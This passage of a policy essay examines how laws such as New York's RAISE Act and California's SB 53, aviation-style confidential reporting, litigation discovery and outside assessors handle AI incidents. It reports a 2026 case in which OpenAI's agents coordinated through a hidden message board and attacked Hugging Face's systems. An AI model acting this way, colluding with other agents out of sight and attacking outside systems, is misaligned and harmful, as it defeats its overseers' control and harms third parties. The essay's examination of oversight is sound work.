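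New York's law would probably have missed the attack too. According to Wiley Rein's summary, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The shorter deadline makes no difference if the law doesn't require a company to report the incident. The EU's definition seems to be broader. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable there but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

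After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On November 18 the state published recommendations that include broader incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training and use (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Officials would learn more from broader reporting, but the public would benefit little if the reports stayed exempt from records requests.

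*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before choosing stricter rules. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. This argument depends on companies disclosing that evidence. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

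### Confidential reports in aviation

The best argument for secrecy comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

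The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, tries to spread safety warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names and other identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, except in cases involving accidents, crimes or people with a recent violation on their record. Few pilots would report their mistakes if they could lose their licences for doing so.

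McGregor argues that AI developers have a similar fear of lawsuits, and some secrecy might persuade them to document near misses. But aviation protects the person who reports, and NASA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database after removing identifying details. SB 53 also keeps the content of reports secret, and it protects large companies as much as individual employees. A channel that published engineers' reports without their names would be closer to the aviation system. California has part of this, because its portal accepts confidential reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

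The other difference is that after a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with its own legal powers instead of relying on confidential reports. Airlines must notify the Board immediately and preserve the wreckage and recorders. The Board publishes its findings and much of the evidence. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in suits for damages, so it can publish conclusions without deciding who should pay. No US agency has a comparable job for AI in general. Without one, confidential reporting gives the public, at most, a company's own account of its worst failures.

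### Lawsuits as a form of regulation

Until such an agency exists, a lawsuit may be the only way to force a company to open its files. *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), by the Stanford law professor Diego Zambrano, argues that discovery partly functions as regulation. Congress relies on private suits to enforce many laws, including those on discrimination and securities fraud, and in those fields Zambrano compares discovery to an agency's subpoenas for company records. The prospect of disclosure can deter harm and change how an industry behaves, including companies that nobody has sued.

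This theory fits several AI cases. The humanities grantees uncovered a careless use of ChatGPT that no inspector had examined, and the *Lokken* plaintiffs obtained an order for records of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board. If discovery serves the public, a judge should weigh its expense against the benefit to other people as well as the sum in dispute. The three-part test for court access, however, is based only on what the claimant needs.

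Most cases with discovery cost less than its critics suggest, but AI cases are probably nearer the expensive end, since they often need software experts and large document searches. In a 2009 survey for the Federal Judicial Center, Emery Lee and Thomas Willging found that the median cost of a federal case with discovery, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. In the most expensive 5% of cases, plaintiffs spent at least $280,000 and defendants at least $300,000. The Supreme Court warned in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that the expense of discovery can push defendants to settle even weak cases.

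Delay is a more serious problem for regulation, as *Benavides* showed. Access is also uneven. A lawyer paid from the winnings will take a wrongful-death case or a class action, but probably not one person's claim over a rejected job application. Arbitration clauses keep other people out of court. And when evidence stays under a protective order, the defendant may change its behavior, but its competitors cannot learn from the mistake.

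Public prosecutors avoid some of these problems because they do not need an injured client or a share of the winnings. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records of the Hugging Face attack, with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead served the company with an investigative subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on November 16, four months after Hugging Face revealed the break-in. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were, and Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). These are still allegations, and much of what OpenAI hands over under the subpoena may stay private unless the state uses it in court.

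Attorneys general can't pursue every case. New York's RAISE Act leaves enforcement mostly to the state's attorney general and doesn't let injured people sue under it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Failures inside the developer's own systems

Frontier developers use their most powerful models internally before release, so some of the most important failures could happen where no agency can see them. A car crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, but when an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own network, there may be no police officer, hospital or customer to record it.

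Outsiders learned of the July attack because it reached another company. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, OpenAI alone would have decided whether to tell anyone. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other incidents, but other developers' silence doesn't show that they have had none.

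SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover systems that the public has never used, but they are confidential, and state officials see the developer's own summary rather than the underlying logs.

### Outside assessors with inside access

A developer can also let outsiders examine its systems, a compromise between relying on the company's own report and waiting for a court to order disclosure. According to Mission Local, OpenAI gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, so that they could study the July attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July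 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done.

METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them in, and OpenAI set the limits. Bank examiners also work inside the companies they check, but they work for government agencies, and a bank cannot send them away. An agreed scope can exclude the most awkward questions, as it did here. The two groups did state what they had agreed not to examine, so readers could see what was missing. Every outside assessment should state this, along with anything the company redacted or delayed.

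California could make outside assessment less dependent on the developer's consent. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits of the leading developers. He has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November recommendations would make independent oversight mandatory. Lawmakers would still have to decide who chooses and pays the assessors. If the developer does both, an assessor who reports a serious problem risks losing the next contract.
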